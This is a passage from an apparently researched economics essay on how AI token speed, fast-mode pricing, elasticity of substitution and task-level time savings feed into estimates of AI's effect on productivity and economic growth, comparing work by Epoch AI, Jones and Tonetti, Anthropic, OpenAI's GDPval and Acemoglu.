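Erdil puts the top speed on H100s at 189 tokens a second for Meta's open model Llama 3 70B and 215 for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. At the settings he calculates to be the best value for customers, the speeds are 107 and 116. Across the five models he examined, the top speed was only 1.6 to 2 times the best-value speed. Better chips raise both speeds, but slowly. Each new generation from Nvidia has increased speed at a given cost by about 25%, and at that rate a tenfold increase would take about ten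 generations. As a rule of thumb, a model with four times as many parameters as another of the same type generates tokens half as fast.

Erdil's top and best-value speeds already assume speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model predicts the next several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. The large model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects. If it accepts 80% of the predictions, he calculates that the method makes Llama 3 70B 66% faster at the same cost, and a model nearly six times larger about twice as fast. The method turns some sequential work into parallel work, but the work done on discarded tokens is wasted.

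A different kind of chip can raise the limit much further. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips at up to 750 tokens a second, as much as 14 times the standard speed. That is 450 times as fast as a person thinks by Aschenbrenner's conversion, or 90 times by Epoch AI's. Standard speeds are far lower. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* gives 62 tokens a second for that model, released in September 2026, and Artificial Analysis measured OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 54. By the same conversions, both models run at roughly 30 to 40 times or 6 to 8 times the speed of human thought.

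### The price of a faster mode

AI companies now sell the same model at several speeds. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists these prices for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026:

| Mode | Price per million output tokens | Compared with standard |
|---|---|---|
| Batch | $20 | 0.5 |
| Background, within 8 hours | $24 | 0.6 |
| Background, within 2 hours | $28 | 0.7 |
| Standard | $40 | 1 |
| Fast | $80 | 2 |
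| Ultrafast, until the end of February 2027 | $120 | 3 |
| Ultrafast, from March 2027 | $240 | 6 |

OpenAI's *Fast mode* promises up to 2.5 times the standard speed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same standard and fast prices for its own leading model, and also offers up to 2.5 times the speed. The premium used to be much higher. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reports that Anthropic originally charged six times the standard price for the same 2.5-fold gain on Claude Opus 4.6. Prices also depend on what speed costs to supply and what competitors charge, so the fall doesn't mean that customers value speed less.

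At double the price per token, fast mode gives a customer half as many tokens for the same budget. If speed and extra copies were interchangeable, nobody would choose fast mode.

Suppose an engineer asks Fable 5.2 to find the cause of a fault, a job that takes 200,000 output tokens, written one after another. At 60 tokens a second, close to the measured speed of Fable 5.1, the model needs 56 minutes and the output costs $8. In fast mode, at 2.5 times that speed, it needs 22 minutes and the output costs $16. The extra $8 saves 33 minutes, so fast mode is worth buying if avoiding an hour's delay is worth at least $14.40. That is a low threshold for a company whose engineer would otherwise sit waiting. If the job also includes an hour of running tests, which fast mode doesn't shorten, it still saves 33 minutes, but the whole job is only 1.4 times faster.

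The purchase shows the minimum those 33 minutes are worth to this buyer, but not how far above it the true value is or what the next 33 minutes would be worth. The buyer could be an engineer who gets more done, an engineer who dislikes waiting, or a company that wants to release a product before a competitor does, and the purchase alone doesn't show which. It also provides no information about the customers who stayed with standard mode.

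Erdil tries to estimate how much customers in general care about speed. He assumes that a token's value rises in proportion to speed raised to some power α, and finds that an α of about 3 best fits the speeds providers offered in 2024, although he uses 4 in some calculations. With an α of 3, customers would pay up to 15.6 times as much per token for 2.5 times the speed. A customer who pays double for that speed-up shows only that their α is at least 0.76. Erdil's estimate is based on what providers offered, not what customers bought, and a single α can't describe how much speed matters in both a live conversation and an overnight job.

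The companies' advice suggests that the value of speed depends mostly on whether someone is waiting. Anthropic recommends fast mode for live debugging, rapid changes to code and tight deadlines, and standard mode for long tasks the model does alone. Those long tasks most resemble the work of an independent digital worker, but a person may be waiting for them too. OpenAI reports that its researchers often start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results the next morning, and that with Ultrafast they can fit several rounds into a working day. Extra copies can't provide this sequential advantage, though OpenAI doesn't say how much more its researchers discovered.

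### Trading, where the first to arrive takes the prize

Stock exchanges sell speed by renting out space beside their own computers, which trading firms pay for to save millionths of a second. One reason is latency arbitrage, which means profiting from a price that is briefly out of date. Suppose a firm is offering to sell a share at £10.01 when news raises the share's value to £10.05. The firm tries to cancel the offer while other firms try to buy at the old price. If a buyer's message arrives first, the buyer gains 4 pence a share at the seller's expense.

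*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) measured these races using nine weeks of messages sent to the London Stock Exchange in 2015 about shares in the FTSE 350 index. The messages include failed attempts to buy or cancel, so they reveal who lost each race, while ordinary trading records show only who won. There was about one race a minute for each large company's shares, and races most commonly lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races made up about a fifth of trading, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses.

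A typical race was worth only about half the smallest step by which a price can move. Aquilina and colleagues extrapolate from London to stock markets worldwide and estimate that firms compete for around $5 billion a year in such races. The total depends on other markets resembling London's in 2015, and it covers only this harmful side of fast trading, not any benefits.

The $5 billion is a transfer, so it doesn't measure what speed adds to the economy. The winner of a race takes money from another trader, and the share price reflects the news a few millionths of a second earlier. Firms that post offers expect to lose some races, and they cover the losses by offering everyone slightly worse prices. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would reduce this cost to investors by 17%. If every firm became ten times faster, they would compete for much the same money and spend more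 on equipment.

OpenAI's suggested uses for Ultrafast include repairing failed systems and analysing market signals. Ending an outage half an hour sooner gives customers half an hour of service they would have lost, while reading a market signal sooner may only change who makes the profit. In drug development, a company that finishes first may take a patent its rival would have had, which is a transfer, but patients also get the drug earlier.

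## Growth models in which slow tasks limit the gain from fast ones

Economists have a standard formula for the overall gain when some steps of a job become faster and others, such as clinical trials of a new drug, don't. The formula uses three numbers: the share of the work that has become faster, how much faster it is, and how easily people can substitute the fast work for the slow work.

The third number is the elasticity of substitution. If one kind of work becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, and people then use 0.5% more of it relative to the other, the elasticity is 0.5. Two kinds of work are complements if the elasticity is below 1, like cooking a meal and serving it, and substitutes if it is above 1, like phone calls and emails.

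### The gain from speeding up part of the work

Suppose some tasks took a share b of the working day before AI and are now g times faster, while the rest take as long as ever. The worker now spends a share h of the day on the fast tasks. With an elasticity of s, the value of the day's output, relative to a day before AI, is

[b^(1/s) × (g × h)^((s−1)/s) + (1 − b)^(1/s) × (1 − h)^((s−1)/s)]^(s/(s−1))

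The first term comes from the fast tasks and the second from the slow ones. The day is most valuable when an extra minute adds the same amount to either kind of task, which happens when

h / (1 − h) = g^(s−1) × b / (1 − b)

Putting this h back into the first expression gives a much simpler result:

gain = [b × g^(s−1) + (1 − b)]^(1/(s−1))

With an elasticity of 0, every product needs the two kinds of work in fixed proportions, and the formula becomes 1 / (b/g + 1 − b). This is Amdahl's law, after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who pointed out in 1967 that extra processors can't speed up the parts of a program that must run in sequence. The gain never exceeds 1 / (1 − b), however large g becomes.

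The formula divides by zero when the elasticity s is exactly 1, so we take the limit as s approaches 1. When s is close to 1, g^(s−1) is approximately 1 + (s − 1) × ln(g), so the bracket is approximately 1 + b × (s − 1) × ln(g). Raising that to the power 1/(s − 1) gives, in the limit, e^(b × ln(g)), which is g^b.

The table applies the formula to a job in which half the time went on tasks that AI has made faster.

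| Elasticity | Gain if 10 times faster | Gain if 100 times faster | Highest possible gain | Share of the day on fast tasks, if 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 2.31 | 3.31 | 4 | 9% |
| 1 | 3.16 | 10 | No limit | 50% |
| 2 | 5.5 | 50.5 | No limit | 99% |

The same hundredfold speed-up doubles output in the first row and multiplies it by fifty in the last. The formula also covers METR's engineer, who became twice as fast at making code changes, with b = 0.5 and g = 2. METR's square-root measure of value has an elasticity of 1, so value rises by a factor of √2, or 41%. If every code change needs its own document, Amdahl's law applies and the gain is 33%.

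Below an elasticity of 1, each further increase in speed also raises output by less than the last. At an elasticity of 0.5, the first tenfold increase multiplies output by 2.31 and the second by only 1.43. The exponent that links speed to output therefore falls from 0.36 at ten times human speed to 0.26 at a hundred times.

The formula also holds only if people move the time they save into the slow tasks. If they divide the day as before, the highest possible gain falls from (1 / (1 − b))^(1/(1−s)) to (1 / (1 − b))^(s/(1−s)). At an elasticity of 0.5, that lowers the figure in the table from 4 to 2.

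### Baumol's cost disease

When fast tasks become 100 times faster at an elasticity of 0.5, the slow tasks grow from half of the working day to 91% of it. Something similar can happen to spending in a whole economy, which William Baumol described in the 1960s and is now called Baumol's cost disease. A string quartet takes as many hours to play today as it did two centuries ago, while a factory worker makes far more in an hour. Musicians' pay has to rise roughly in line with factory pay, or few people would become musicians, so concerts become more expensive compared with goods. If people want nearly as many concerts as before, they spend a growing share of their money on them.

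This slows growth because, by Hulten's theorem, a small improvement in some tasks raises total output by the improvement multiplied by those tasks' share of costs. Making the fast tasks another 1% faster adds 0.5% to output when they account for half of all costs, but only 0.09% when they account for 9%. Growth drifts towards the rate at which the slow tasks improve. Despite its name, the "disease" doesn't make anyone poorer, and the worker in the table still produces 3.3 times as much.

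Epoch AI notes that farming made up most of the economy in many pre-industrial societies but is now only 1% to 2% of US output. Computing may be a closer parallel to AI. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones's estimate that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet US income per person kept growing at about 2% a year, its average rate since 1870. Jones allows that growth might have slowed without computers, so we can't infer from the steady trend how much they contributed.

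### Weak links in the whole economy

Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this reasoning to AI in 2017. In their model, producing anything requires many complementary tasks. Machines take over more of them each year, and people concentrate on the rest. If the machines have all the capital they need, output per person is proportional to (1 / (1 − β))^(1/(1−s)), where β is the share of tasks that machines do. This is the same expression as the ceiling on a worker's gain.

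If machines take over a constant fraction x of the remaining tasks each year, output per person grows at a rate of about x / (1 − s), where s is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If x is 2% and s is 0.5, growth is 4% a year, and it stays at 4% even when machines do 99% of the tasks. Continuous automation can therefore produce steady growth. Aghion and his co-authors also found that growth could explode if AI fully automated both production and research.

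Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the slow tasks "weak links" and let companies choose which tasks to automate. A company gives a task to a machine as soon as the machine is cheaper than a person. At that moment the two cost the same, so the switch gains almost nothing. The gain comes later, because machines improve faster than people. Jones and Tonetti estimate the difference in their rates of improvement at 3.6 percentage points a year or more for US private business since 1950.

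To measure past automation, they used ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and rate how far machines had taken over each one. By this measure, the automated share in private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Had it stayed at 33%, they calculate, the country would have missed at least 87% of its later growth in total factor productivity. The estimates depend heavily on ChatGPT's ratings. If automation went half as fast as those ratings indicate, the minimum difference between machines and people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

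Jones and Tonetti also calculate how much output would rise if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks while everything else stayed the same, using an elasticity of 0.3. Infinite productivity in software, which is about 2% of the US economy, would raise output by roughly 1%. They assume that cognitive work that people could do remotely earns about a third of national income, and infinite productivity there would raise output by just under a fifth. These figures use the lower of the two ceilings, in which nobody moves to other tasks. If all the labour and capital used for cognitive work could move to other tasks and be equally useful there, the gain would be about 78%.

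### Two simulated futures

For their growth forecasts, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Higher output pays for more research, research improves the machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks. Whether growth eventually explodes depends on how strong this loop is, which they approximate as

(yearly improvement of people + x / (1 − s)) / yearly growth of total output

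A value of 2 means that 1% more output eventually leads to another 2%, so growth keeps accelerating. If the value is below 1, each round is smaller than the last and growth settles at a constant rate.

In the first simulation, machines improve at the rate seen across private business. People improve by 0.5% a year, companies initially automate 1.7% of the remaining tasks a year, and output grows by 3%, so the strength of the loop is about 1 (0.95 in the full model). Growth in income per person rises slowly, from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, people are only 13% richer than they would be if growth stayed at 2%. For about 75 years, the results look the same whether machines can eventually do every task or 3% of tasks always need a person. In the very long run, the simulated economy's growth approaches 19% a year, but that figure depends heavily on the strength of the loop. It would be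 9% if the strength were 0.90 instead of 0.95.

In the second simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people. Companies initially automate 4% of the remaining tasks a year, and the loop has a strength of about 2. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people always have to do some essential tasks. No real economy could reach infinite income, so this result only means that nothing in the model limits growth once people are no longer needed.

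The second simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year, a pace the United States hasn't sustained since then, so it is more useful for showing what might follow a break with past trends than for forecasting growth in particular years. The numbers also differ between versions of the work. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), a set of slides from May, puts growth in the fast case at 13% in 2040. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), a blog post from July, gives the elasticity in the model as 0.2.

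### Physical inputs

In Jones and Tonetti's model, the weak links are tasks that people still do. *Hardware and Software* (Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka, 2024) instead divides all production into physical action and the instructions that guide it. "Hardware" performs the action and includes human muscles, machines and computer chips. "Software" supplies the instructions and includes human thought and computer programs. People and machines can replace each other within each category, but hardware and software are complements, with an elasticity of substitution between 0 and 1.

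Faster digital workers add only to software. A construction firm might get a year's worth of building plans in a morning, but it would still have the same cranes and bricklayers. By the gain formula, with hardware as the slow half of production and an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of extra thinking could raise output more than twofold as long as the hardware stayed the same. (The ceiling is 2 here because thought can't turn into cranes.)

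Growiec and colleagues still expect growth to become about ten times faster. Copying a program costs almost nothing, so once software can do all the thinking, the supply of thought depends only on the number of chips. An economy can add chips and machines faster than it can add people. Growth then depends on how fast it can accumulate hardware, much as growth in Hanson's em economy depends on how fast factories can make workers. The framework leaves out energy and raw materials, assuming they stay cheap and plentiful, but they are among the limits most likely to matter if factories start multiplying.

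### What if the slow tasks speed up too?

The main argument against weak-link forecasts is that slow tasks won't stay slow, because anyone who can speed one up stands to earn a great deal. In the table's example, with fast tasks 100 times faster and an elasticity of 0.5, output is 3.31 times its old level. Doubling the speed of the fast tasks from there raises that to only 3.49, but doubling the speed of the slow tasks instead raises it to 6.14.

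Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that inventors in Jones and Tonetti's model can't concentrate on the bottlenecks, because a single stock of ideas improves all tasks in a fixed pattern. Coey is right about the model, but the incentive to speed up bottlenecks doesn't show that inventors will succeed. Live music and nursing have offered the same reward for decades and have remained slow. The objection therefore depends on AI making such inventions easier, as well as more profitable.

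Robots are the most obvious way to increase the share of work that is sped up. If the share that is 100 times faster rises from 50% to 95%, the gain at an elasticity of 0.5 rises from 3.31 to about 48. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match a typical person at general physical work by around 2030, and growth to reach at least 30% a year by 2040. The post points out that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI. Its case for robots is weaker, because it extends the rapid progress on cognitive benchmarks to physical work and cites promising research on dexterity, but getting a robot to perform a task in a laboratory is a long way from producing enough robots to replace most manual workers.

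Bayesian Investor concludes that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. That goes too far, because something else, such as energy, would then be scarce, and the elasticity between that and everything else would matter instead. Bayesian Investor in fact expects energy to limit growth after 2030. Jones also expects growth to accelerate once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, but he thinks this will take decades longer than Bayesian Investor does.

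Companies can also reorganise around whatever has become cheaper. During the Covid-19 pandemic, doctors replaced many visits with video calls, which few clinics would have tried if patients could have come in as usual. Growiec and colleagues note that substitution becomes easier when producers can choose between technologies. Even in Jones and Tonetti's model, machines replace people more easily when companies have time to change which tasks they automate. An elasticity estimated from a few years of data may therefore be too low for a forecast covering several decades.

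Coey suggests two further changes that would raise the forecasts. A model could treat digital workers as a separate kind of labour that grows with investment in AI, and it could let machines help people with slow tasks instead of only replacing them. For example, a nurse with a good diagnostic assistant might see more patients. Coey hasn't built a model with either change, so it isn't clear how much difference they would make.

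### Automating all remote work

Epoch AI estimated what would happen if AI could do all work that a person can do from home with a computer, while physical work stayed as it is. It used GPT-4o to classify the tasks in a US government database of occupations and found that 34% could be done remotely. It then assumed that AI would multiply the supply of remote work by 100 to 1,000, and that half the people who lost remote work would move to other tasks.

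The US economy doubles in size with an elasticity of 0.5 and grows more than tenfold with an elasticity of 10. Epoch AI's analyst considers the second outcome more likely. Over ten years, these increases would mean annual growth of more than 7% and more than 25%, respectively.

Epoch AI's lower estimate is much higher than Jones and Tonetti's figure for cognitive work, although both start with about a third of the economy. Most of the difference comes from two assumptions.

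| Elasticity | What displaced workers do | Size of the economy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Nobody moves to other tasks | 1.2 times as large (Jones and Tonetti) |
| 0.5 | Nobody moves to other tasks | 1.5 times |
| 0.5 | Half move to physical tasks | About 2 times (Epoch AI, lower estimate) |
| 10 | Half move to physical tasks | More than 10 times (Epoch AI, higher estimate) |

The third row is right only if office workers would be as useful in physical work as the people already doing it. It also leaves out capital. If a million accountants became builders, output would rise by less than the row shows until they had enough tools and sites.

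### GATE and its main settings

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a larger model that anyone can run online with their own assumptions. In the first of its three parts, investment buys chips and better algorithms, which together determine "effective compute", the useful computing available for AI. In the second, some of this computing trains larger models, which can automate a greater share of tasks, and the rest runs digital workers. The number of digital workers in each task is the computing assigned to that task divided by the computing needed to do one person's work. Thinking speed has no separate role, as in Epoch AI's other counts of digital workers.

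The third part calculates output as

Y = A × T^(1−α−μ) × K^α × F^μ

where A is a fixed level of technology, K is ordinary capital, F is something in fixed supply such as land, and T combines all the tasks done by people and digital workers. Some of the extra output then pays for more AI.

The elasticity between tasks is one of the settings that matter most. Users can choose any value below 1 but none above it, so GATE can't reproduce Epoch AI's own higher estimate for remote work. Another setting controls what happens to displaced workers. By default, they move freely to tasks that AI can't do yet, which loosens the bottleneck; in the alternative, they never work again. The paper describes the first option as relatively aggressive and the second as extremely conservative, and the current version has no option in between.

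Users also choose how much effective compute AI needs before it can do every task. This setting has a large effect because, when the elasticity is below 1, T has a ceiling while some tasks still need people. Once no tasks need people, T can grow with computing. Other settings control the returns to research, the cost of expanding chip production quickly and the physical limits on chip efficiency.

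Tasks are complements to each other, but the formula for Y fixes another important elasticity, the one between T, capital and land, at 1. If the exponent on T were 0.6, for example, a hundredfold increase in completed tasks would make output 16 times larger without any more capital or land. Growiec and colleagues would rule that out. On the other hand, GATE has no technological progress outside AI and no new kinds of work, and it doesn't distinguish between manual and cognitive tasks.

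Forecasts can differ widely even with the same elasticity. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, uses 0.5 in all three of its scenarios for 2030. US output is 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher than it would be without AI, depending mainly on how many tasks AI can do, how widely people use it and how much it saves each time. In the most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work but adds only 0.6% to the stock of ideas by 2030, because research still needs physical work and its benefits take decades to build up. Korinek and colleagues think this is probably an underestimate, since they leave out some of the ways research and automation speed each other up.

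### Evidence on the elasticity

Nobody has measured the elasticity between the work of digital workers and everything else, so forecasters borrow estimates from other parts of the economy. Jones and Tonetti rely mostly on studies of how easily capital replaces labour. A review of many such studies argues for an average of 0.3, and two more recent papers find 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these as upper limits for the elasticity between tasks, because companies can also replace labour by automating more tasks. Korinek and colleagues take their value of 0.5 from an estimate for three broad groups of occupations, though they acknowledge that other studies find values above 1.

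Spending on computers also suggests a low elasticity. As computing became much cheaper, the share of US business income paid to computers fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, as expected if computing and other inputs are complements. But the share had risen from 3.7% in the late 1990s, when computer prices were also falling fast. Companies were probably finding new uses for computers, and they might do the same with AI.

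Epoch AI's argument for a high elasticity starts with the pandemic. About a third of US workers began working from home, yet output fell by only about 9% between the end of 2019 and the spring of 2020, and much of that may have come from people who stopped working altogether. Epoch AI fitted a model to the data and got an elasticity of 12.9, but it warns against taking that figure seriously. More fundamentally, the episode is weak evidence of a high elasticity because most people who went home kept doing the same jobs, so it mainly shows that many tasks didn't need an office. Epoch AI accepts this as a possible explanation and replies that a larger share of remote tasks would also make automation more valuable. That is true, but an elasticity below 1 would still put a ceiling on the gain from automation.

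Epoch AI's other evidence is a review of 682 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between skilled and unskilled workers. Most fall between 1 and 3, and the review's estimate is about 4 after correcting for a tendency to publish low values. Skilled work is only a rough stand-in for remote work, since some skilled workers, such as surgeons and electricians, work mostly in person. For a pessimistic value, Epoch AI uses the elasticity of about 0.5 between food and other goods, reasoning that few things are harder to replace than food.

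When a sector becomes more productive, its share of the economy can shrink or grow. Farming's share shrank, but textiles grew into one of Britain's main industries after mechanical looms and spinning machines arrived. Britain could sell much of its cloth abroad, which the world as a whole can't do, so farming is probably the better guide to a technology that spreads everywhere.

All the statistical estimates come from fairly small changes, such as a rise in the number of graduates or a fall in the price of machinery, but Epoch AI applies them to a supply of remote work that grows by a factor of 100 to 1,000. An elasticity of 4 might describe how a company responds to 10% more graduates and still be far too high for a company with 1,000 times as many, because it would have run out of useful work for them.

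## Estimates that scale up time saved on single tasks

Economists can also estimate AI's effect on the whole economy from the time it saves on single tasks. They list the tasks people do in every occupation, estimate which ones AI speeds up and by how much, weight each task by the wages paid for it, and add up the results. The last step uses Hulten's theorem, which lets them leave out the elasticity of substitution when speed-ups are small, but AI companies report large ones.

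### Hulten's theorem

For a whole economy, Hulten (1978) weighted each industry's productivity growth by its sales divided by GDP:

growth in total factor productivity = sum over industries of (sales / GDP) × growth in the industry's productivity

Hulten's theorem implies that if an industry with sales worth 3% of GDP becomes 1% more productive, total factor productivity rises by 0.03%, however easily customers can replace what the industry makes. The theorem assumes competitive markets, where labour and capital already go wherever they are worth most. An extra hour of work is then worth about the same everywhere, so when one industry improves slightly, moving a few hours into or out of it hardly changes total output. The gain is almost entirely the direct saving on what people were already buying.

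A large change also shifts what people spend on, so the original weights no longer apply. David Baqaee's essay in EconomicDynamics (2021) compares Walmart with the entire US electricity industry. Each has sales of about 3% of GDP, so by the theorem a 1% fall in productivity would do equal damage in either. But a collapse in electricity production would be far worse than a collapse at Walmart, because shoppers could go to another store, while electricity users would have to pay much more for the remaining power.

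Cunningham calculates how quickly the approximation becomes inaccurate for one person's working day. If AI makes half of the work 1.1 times as fast, output rises by 4.8% to 5.0% at any elasticity from 0 to 2. If AI makes a tenth of the work five times as fast, the gain depends heavily on the elasticity and on whether that tenth is a share of the working day before AI or with it.

| Elasticity | Gain if the tasks took 10% of the day before AI | Gain if the tasks take 10% of the day with AI |
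|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.7% | 40.0% |
| 0.5 | 12.0% | 26.2% |
| 1 | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| 2 | 40.0% | 8.7% |

The columns differ because people change how they spend their time. At an elasticity of 2, tasks that now take 10% of the day took about 2% before AI. The two columns agree at an elasticity of 1, where the share of time stays the same. Anyone who applies Hulten's theorem to the logarithm of a fivefold speed-up is in effect assuming an elasticity of 1.

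### From 100,000 conversations to 1.8 points a year

Tamkin and McCrory (2025), in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, applied the method to Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They matched 100,000 conversations to tasks in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. For each conversation, Claude estimated how long the task would have taken a competent professional without AI and how long the user had spent on it with Claude. By these estimates, the average task would have taken about 1.4 hours without AI, and AI cut the time by about 80%, a fivefold task speed-up.

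Claude also estimated how people in each occupation divide their time. For example, it estimated that programmers spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code. If programmers earned 1% of all US wages, that task would have a weight of 0.23%, and making it five times faster would add 0.23% × ln 5, or about 0.37%, to labour productivity. Tamkin and McCrory did this for every task and added up the results, assuming no speed-up for tasks that didn't appear in the conversations.

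People regularly use Claude for tasks that account for about 11% of wages. METR summarises the calculation as 0.11 × ln 5, which is about 0.177, a gain of roughly 17%. If the whole economy takes ten years to adopt AI, that adds 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, which would double its rate since 2019. The gain in total factor productivity is smaller, at 1.1 points a year, because labour receives only about 60% of national income. Tamkin and McCrory assume that companies respond by investing in more capital, which supplies the rest of the rise in output per hour.

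The 80% is the weakest input because Claude estimated both of the times used to calculate it. Tamkin and McCrory tested Claude on 1,000 software tasks with recorded completion times. Claude's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, close to the 0.50 for the developers' own estimates, even though Claude saw only a title and a short description. But this tested only estimates of how long a task takes without AI. They did not run a similar test for the time users spent with Claude, and transcripts don't include the checking and rewriting users did after closing the chat.

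These estimates are sensitive to unseen work. They imply that an average task falls from 84 minutes to 17. If the user then spends another 20 minutes checking and finishing the work, the speed-up drops from 5 times to 2.3 times, and the yearly gain drops from 1.8 percentage points to 0.9.

### Counting the tasks that fail

In January 2026, Anthropic repeated the exercise with a million Claude conversations and a million records from businesses whose software connects directly to its models. It again estimated 1.8 points a year from each set. When it multiplied the gain on each task by Claude's success rate, as judged by Claude, the estimate fell to 1.2 points for conversations and 1.0 for business use. In business use, success rates ranged from around 60% for tasks of less than an hour to 45% for those of five hours or more.

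Anthropic also tried different elasticities of substitution between the tasks within a job. With an elasticity of 0.5, still accounting for failures, the gain falls to 0.8 points for conversations and 0.6 points for business use. With an elasticity of 1.5, and without accounting for failures, it rises to 2.2 to 2.6 points.

Multiplying by the success rate leaves out the time lost on failed attempts. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes without AI and 12 with it, and AI succeeds two times in three. Anthropic's adjustment reduces the speed-up from 5 to about 2.9. But a worker who discovers the failure only at the end has lost 12 minutes and still has an hour's work to do. The average is then 12 + 60/3 = 32 minutes, a speed-up of only 1.9, and the yearly gain would be about 0.7 points instead of 1.2. Anthropic's adjustment is right if workers can tell in advance which parts of a task AI will get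 right and use it only for those.

GDPval, OpenAI's test of office work, does account for failures. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, whose workers together earn $3 trillion a year. For the 220 tasks they released publicly, Patwardhan and colleagues calculated speed and cost, both for the model's draft alone and for a process in which an expert reviews the draft and, if it fails, either redoes the work or keeps asking for new drafts.

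| Model | Drafts that beat the expert's | Speed, draft alone | Speed, one try then redo | Speed, repeated tries | Cost, draft alone | Cost, one try then redo | Cost, repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× | 5,172× | 0.90× | 0.53× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× | 1,265× | 1.06× | 1.22× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× | 480× | 1.13× | 1.47× |
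| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× | 474× | 1.18× | 1.63× |

All the ratios compare the model with an expert working alone, so a cost ratio of 474× means the model was 474 times cheaper. GPT-5's draft cost about 76 cents, compared with $361 for the expert's time, but reviewing that draft cost $86.

The slowest model in the table saves the most time. Reviewing a draft takes 27% as long as doing the task, so even a model that wrote instantly would have to beat the expert on more than 27% of tasks to save any time. GPT-4o falls far short of that, and asking it for more drafts wastes more time, because the expert would have to review eight on average to find one worth using.

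If we replace the fivefold speed-up in Anthropic's formula with GDPval's ratios, the ratio of 90 for drafting alone gives 5 percentage points of extra growth a year, 1.39 gives 0.4, and 1.12 gives 0.1. The two lower growth figures are probably too pessimistic for the work people bring to a chatbot, because GDPval's tasks are much longer than the average Claude conversation and the models won more often on short tasks.

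GDPval gives the model all the context it needs. In a separate test with prompts less than half as long, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. Patwardhan and colleagues also leave out the cost of serious mistakes. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing drafts as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong in real use, and one of those could cost more than many good drafts save.

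### Why Acemoglu's estimate is fifteen times lower

The economist Daron Acemoglu had used the same theorem in 2024 and found almost no effect. The published version, *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average saving on each. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* explains that he starts from an estimate that AI could help with about 20% of tasks and counts only the 23% of those that companies would find worth automating, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. He assumes that AI saves 27% of labour costs on these tasks, and that labour makes up a little over half of their total cost. This gives a rise in total factor productivity of about 0.7% over ten years.

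Anthropic's original inputs imply 10.6% over the same period. The table uses a labour share of 0.57, Acemoglu's figure for the industries most exposed to AI.

| Input | Anthropic, November 2025 | Acemoglu | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work that AI speeds up | 11% | 4.6% | 2.4 |
| Saving on each task | 80% | 27% | 3.0 |
| Number that goes into the formula | ln 5 = 1.61 | 0.27 | a further 2.0 |
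| Labour's share of income or costs | 0.60 | 0.57 | 1.05 |
| Rise in total factor productivity over ten years | 10.6% | 0.7% | 15 |

The saving on each task affects the estimate most. Acemoglu's 27% is the average of the savings found in a controlled trial on writing (40%) and a study of customer support staff whose company gradually introduced an AI assistant (14%). Both studies measured people's actual performance, which is much better than asking a chatbot to guess, but they covered early language models and only two kinds of work. Acemoglu thinks 27% may be too high for the whole economy because the studies covered tasks that are easy to learn. Allowing for harder tasks lowers his estimate of the overall productivity gain to about 0.5%.

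The share of work looks like the most outdated part of Acemoglu's estimate. He starts with more tasks than Anthropic found people using Claude for, then reduces the share to 4.6% based on a study of computer vision, where a company often has to pay for a system built for one task. A general language model can do many tasks without that expense. If companies found all the exposed tasks worth automating, his other inputs would give about 3% over ten years instead of 0.7%.

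The remaining factor of two comes from the formula. Acemoglu uses the percentage saving, and Anthropic uses the logarithm of the speed-up. The two are nearly identical for a small saving (5% becomes 0.051), but 80% becomes 1.61. The percentage gives roughly the result for an elasticity of 0, where people keep the same mix of tasks, while the logarithm corresponds to an elasticity of 1. The two estimates therefore also rest on different assumptions about substitution, although neither appears to require an elasticity.

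### Selection within task categories

Anthropic's 11% comes from real usage, but it depends on how often a task must appear before Anthropic counts it. In a sample of a million conversations, Anthropic counted only tasks that appeared at least 200 times, and it chose that threshold because it reproduced the earlier estimate of 1.8 points. Counting every task that appeared at least 15 times would have given roughly 5 points. Anthropic then assumes that AI speeds up each counted task for every worker who does it. A larger sample with the same threshold therefore produces a larger estimate, even if neither the AI nor its users have changed.

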